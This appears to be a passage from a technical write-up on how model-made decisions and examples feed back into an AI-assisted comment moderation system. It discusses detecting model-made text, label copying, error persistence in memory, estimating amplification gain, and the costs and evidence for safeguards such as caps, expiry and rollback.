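A moderator's explanation may be only a sentence or two. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three detectors that score how predictable a text is. With false alarms held at about 5%, the best caught 59% of model-made texts at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. They didn't test the leading models that Desai and colleagues used, which might do better.

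A detector tuned on long texts can also misfire on short ones. Its score is an average over tokens, so the scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter. If their mean stays the same, the share of human texts with *n* tokens that the detector wrongly flags is

1 − Φ(z √(n / n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human mean at the original length, n₀. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms at 200 tokens gives 12% at 50. In the real tests, one detector's threshold, set for 5% at 200 tokens, wrongly flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. Another flagged only 1%, because its mean score for human text fell with length, but it also missed more model-made text. The site should therefore set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, using its own human-written text.

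Even then, a detector may be more useful for estimating the share of model-made text than for identifying individual entries. Suppose the store holds 10,000 explanations of 50 tokens, of which 2,000 are model-made. At the rates above, the detector flags 440 of the model-made explanations (22%) and 400 of the human-written ones (5%), so deleting everything it flags would remove almost as much human text as model text. But the overall flag rate of 8.4% gives the correct model-made share, (8.4 − 5) / (22 − 5) = 20%.

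It is even harder to tell whether a model made a bare "keep" or "remove" decision. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained a detector to recognise model-made ratings from the ratings and the rated texts. On one preference dataset, its F1 score was 63.9% for a single judgement and 85.0% for groups of 16 from the same source, while guessing would score about 50%. Merging the rating scale into fewer levels and mixing judgements from several models each lowered the score. A choice between two labels gives a detector very little information, so the site should mark old decisions of unknown origin as unknown and treat them as model-made until someone checks them.

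### Comparison samples

Every month, the site gives a random sample of new comments to people who see neither the model's answer nor any retrieved cases. It also includes more comments from small topics, where a few early decisions can have a large effect, and reports their results separately. With 300 random comments, an estimated error rate of 10% has a margin of about 3.4 points either way. At two minutes per comment, judging them takes ten hours, or twenty if two people judge each one. Including some comments from earlier months shows whether the judges' standards have changed. The site can add most of these answers to the store afterwards, but it should keep some out as a permanent test set.

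The model also answers a random 5% of comments a second time, without retrieval. The site acts only on the usual answer and doesn't save the second one to the store, so the comparison doesn't affect readers or the store. If removals rise only in the answers with retrieval, the cause is probably the store rather than a change in what readers write. Comparing both sets of answers with the independent human judgements shows whether retrieval helps.

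### Testing for copying

A model can appear to learn from its examples when it's only repeating their labels. To distinguish the two, Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, showed models labelled pictures and asked them to label a new one under three conditions. The examples had their real labels in the standard condition, while in the shuffled condition the same labels were attached to the wrong pictures. In the remapped condition, each class had an arbitrary name, such as "alpha", so a model could do better than chance only by learning the names from the examples. Rostami also measured the copy rate, the share of answers that matched the label on the most recent example.

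The table shows accuracy on photographs from four classes, where guessing would give 25%. The larger number of examples was 16 for the Qwen models and 8 for SmolVLM.

| Model | Real labels, no examples | Real labels, with examples | Remapped labels, no examples | Remapped labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% | 73% | 28% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% | 79% | 32% | 80% |

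The smaller Qwen model learned little from the examples, and they damaged its performance. SmolVLM kept most of its accuracy but didn't learn the new names. The larger Qwen model did learn them. Each run used only about 25 test pictures, so chance could explain differences of ten points, but not a fall of 50.

Most of the smaller Qwen model's accuracy loss came with the first example, when accuracy fell to 43% and the copy rate reached 83%. Because Rostami drew the examples at random from four equally common classes, a model that ignored the examples would have matched the latest label only about 25% of the time. The model also performed about equally well with real and shuffled labels. Ignoring the labels could explain this, but so could copying the latest one, since the latest picture was usually unrelated to the new one in both conditions.

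One of four commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also lost accuracy, and the copying wasn't only a result of small models reading images poorly. Claude's accuracy fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered, although it could still learn remapped labels. Results from one model are therefore a poor predictor of results from another.

Rostami limited the number of examples according to the copy rate, which left accuracy on remapped labels at 21%, no better than guessing. This wasn't a fair test of whether the limit protects accuracy on real labels, because a model that sees fewer examples has less chance to learn invented names. Training a small adapter on a different, artificial task worked much better, raising accuracy on remapped photograph labels from 34% to 71%.

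The copy rate needs adjusting for a system that retrieves similar cases. If the nearest example has the right label for 85% of comments, a model that ignores examples and is right 95% of the time would still match that label about 82% of the time. To measure copying alone, the moderation site can switch the nearest example's label and run the same comment again. If 30 of 200 answers switch with it, that label determined 15% of the answers. The site can also test whether the model learns anything from the examples by replacing "keep" and "remove" with "A" and "B", without saying which is which.

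### Following one error

Copying tests cover a single step, but an error can also survive in storage and return later. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement at the third turn of each of 144 conversations with a model that had a long-term memory, then tracked the error for 12 more turns. The false answer differed from a correct one only in that statement. In parallel versions of each conversation, the error reached the memory, the simulated user's next question, both, or neither.

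The researchers compared the versions where the error took both routes with the clean ones, using two models with 7 billion weights. One turn after the error, the share of ordinary answers containing the false statement was 58 and 64 percentage points higher than in the clean versions. After 12 turns, the difference was only 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions about the subject. One turn after the error, the models gave the false statement in answer to direct questions 94 and 77 points more often than in the clean versions. The error also raised the probability of the false answer relative to the correct one, even when it no longer appeared in ordinary answers.

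The error appeared less often in ordinary answers partly because it faded and partly because the conversation moved to other subjects. A memory that the system kept rewriting gradually lost the error, while one made of separate entries kept it. An example store is closer to the second kind, so a wrong decision can remain unused for months and then affect the decision on a similar comment.

Three turns after the error, the researchers restored one model's conversation, memory or both to the clean versions. They then measured the remaining effect as the average increase in wrong answers to direct questions.

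| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | none |
| Conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

These repairs are a best case because the researchers had clean copies of everything. They also kept only conversations where the error had entered the memory, so the results don't show how often that happens. A language model judged whether answers contained the error. A second model repeated the judging and found lower rates, but the same direction of effect in all 72 comparisons.

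For a similar test, the moderation site can make two copies of its store and add one wrong removal, "Damn this weather", to one of them. It then processes the next 1,000 comments with both, using deterministic answers to rule out random differences. At regular intervals, it compares the new decisions, the entries saved in each store, and the answers to 20 test comments with mild swearing. If only two of the 1,000 ordinary decisions differ but six of the 20 test answers do, the error has persisted in a part of the store that everyday traffic rarely uses.

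### Estimating the gain

To estimate how strongly the examples spread a habit, the site needs to vary how many of them show it. Suppose the habit is removing mild swearing that the rules allow. The site takes 200 comments with such swearing and retrieves ten similar past cases for each. It runs each comment through the model with all ten cases correctly marked "keep", then with two randomly chosen cases switched to "remove", and then with four switched.

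| Examples showing the habit | New answers showing it | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 of 200 | 2% | ±2 points |
| 20% | 36 of 200 | 18% | ±5 points |
| 40% | 68 of 200 | 34% | ±7 points |

The rate rises by 32 percentage points as the share of examples rises by 40, so the gain, g, is 0.8. If the answers keep replacing the examples and the baseline rate, b, is 2%, the predicted long-run rate is b / (1 − g) = 2% / 0.2 = 10%.

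This forecast is much less certain than it looks. The standard error of each rate is √(p(1 − p) / 200), which is about 1.0 point for the first row and 3.3 for the last. The standard error of the gain is √(1.0² + 3.3²) / 40, or about 0.09, so the gain's 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.97. Even if *b* were exactly 2%, the long-run rate could be from 5% to nearly 70%. With 800 answers per row, the range would narrow to roughly 7% to 17%. Using the same comments in every row usually makes the comparison more precise than these figures, but reusing the same few examples for many comments makes it less precise.

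Now suppose half the examples in every prompt are independent human decisions that never show the habit. If a share *p* of the model-made examples show it, only p/2 of the whole prompt does, so

next p = 2% + 0.8 × p/2 = 2% + 0.4p

The gain falls to 0.4 and the long-run rate to about 3.3%. The forecast becomes much less sensitive to errors in the estimated gain. The interval that gave long-run rates of 5% to 70% now gives 2.9% to 3.9%, again with *b* fixed at 2%.

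The human examples have to be independent of the model. If they come from moderators who saw the model's suggestions and removed 8% of these comments, the long-run rate is (2% + 0.4 × 8%) / 0.6, or 8.7%, and the site would gain very little from filling half of every prompt with human decisions.

The runs without retrieval can be used to check the straight-line forecast. If the model only blends its prior with its examples, the long-run rate equals the prior, so the model should remove about 10% of these comments when it sees no examples. A very different result would mean that the forecast leaves something out. For example, the gain may be higher when the habit is common than when it's rare, or the closest example may affect the output far more than the rest.

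A high gain isn't harmful in itself, because it also lets correct examples improve a model's decisions. If the independent sample shows that the spreading behaviour is right, the site can leave it alone. Otherwise, the site should first correct the examples that contain the behaviour, then reduce the model-made share of each prompt, and repeat the test to see whether the gain has fallen.

### Signs that mislead

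Agreement between moderators can rise without their decisions improving. Suppose moderators are evenly split on each of 100 difficult comments, so the removal rate is 50% and two moderators agree about half the time. A year later, after seeing the same stored examples, they all remove the same 50 comments and keep the other 50. Agreement is now 100%, but the decisions may be no better, and the site can no longer use disagreement to identify difficult comments. The removal rate is still 50%, so tracking it alone would miss this change.

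Averages can hide other losses of variety. The average length of explanations can stay the same while more and more of them use the same sentence, and opposite drifts in different topics can cancel out in the overall average. The site should track removal rates by topic, how often independent judges disagree, and how many different reasons the explanations give.

A model's score can also rise because the people who wrote the reference labels saw its suggestions, as with the inflated F1 scores described earlier. The site should therefore score the model only on the independent sample.

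### Costs and evidence for each safeguard

Labeling examples by origin takes almost no effort once the software records the labels. The experiments described earlier suggest that labels do little by themselves, but the site needs them to limit model-made examples or trace the effects of those examples.

A cap on model-made examples also does little harm where there are plenty of human decisions. The site should apply it to each prompt, not just to the whole store, because new topics may have few human decisions. With only two relevant human decisions, a half-and-half cap limits the prompt to four examples or forces the software to add human decisions that are less similar. Self-Instruct used a similar quota but didn't test the method without it. The arithmetic above gives good reason to expect a benefit, though its size in a real store is uncertain.

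Evidence from training doesn't provide a reliable number for the cap. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with 0.4 to 12 billion weights stayed stable with up to 20% synthetic data and got worse above 30%. It also reports that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, declined two to three rounds before accuracy did, but the experiments ran for at most three rounds. The paper also puts the synthetic share of Self-Instruct's data at about 10%, although GPT-3 generated the examples in Self-Instruct's main training set. So the 20% figure is at best a rough starting point for a site's own tests.

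Fresh human labels are the most expensive safeguard and the best supported by evidence. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that, in its statistical setting, repeated training without new human data can't reduce the error below the first model's, however large the synthetic samples are. In several of the language-model experiments described earlier, a 10% share of human text greatly reduced the damage. To limit the cost, the site can focus its labelling on new topics and on behaviours with a high estimated gain, and label only a small random sample of everything else.

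Expiry dates are easy to add but can remove the wrong entries. The moderation site's 1,000 original human decisions are its oldest entries, so a rule that deletes everything after a year could leave a store made almost entirely by the model. A better rule is to stop using model-made entries after a set period unless a person approves them again, and to review human entries when the relevant policy changes. *TRACE*'s approach of giving each statement its own period of validity suits this rule better than a single age limit. Like replacing the store, expiry makes a habit reach its long-run rate sooner, whether that rate is better or worse. The effect of expiry on amplification remains largely untested.

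Contrasting examples need no new labels if the store already contains both answers, but they leave less room for closer matches. The studies described earlier covered only single prompts and one round of training, so they don't show whether contrasting examples slow a habit's growth over repeated rounds.

Removing a bad example's descendants is the most complicated safeguard to build. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on agent memory offered a way to roll back changes, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, have since measured both in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. Their software follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, actions and answers that used it. It keeps anything with independent support and redoes the affected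 steps that the final answer needs.

The next table compares this method with two alternatives. "Error returned" is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Correct answer restored | Error returned | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
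| Trace links and redo affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace links and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Redoing nearly everything made the repair last much longer but took about four times the resources. The researchers told the software which memories were faulty, whereas a real system would also have to find them. The test provides little evidence about cleaning up memories derived from a bad one, because the software classified 141 of 143 such memories as having other support. A memory passed this check if it had a single unaffected source, even one that supported only part of it.

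Errors involving outdated records that should have been deleted or updated returned most often, in 78.1% of repaired cases. A moderation site would face the same problem after a rule change, so it should withdraw every decision made under the old rule until someone has checked it. If a model has already trained on those decisions, the site also needs to retrain the initial model on corrected data.
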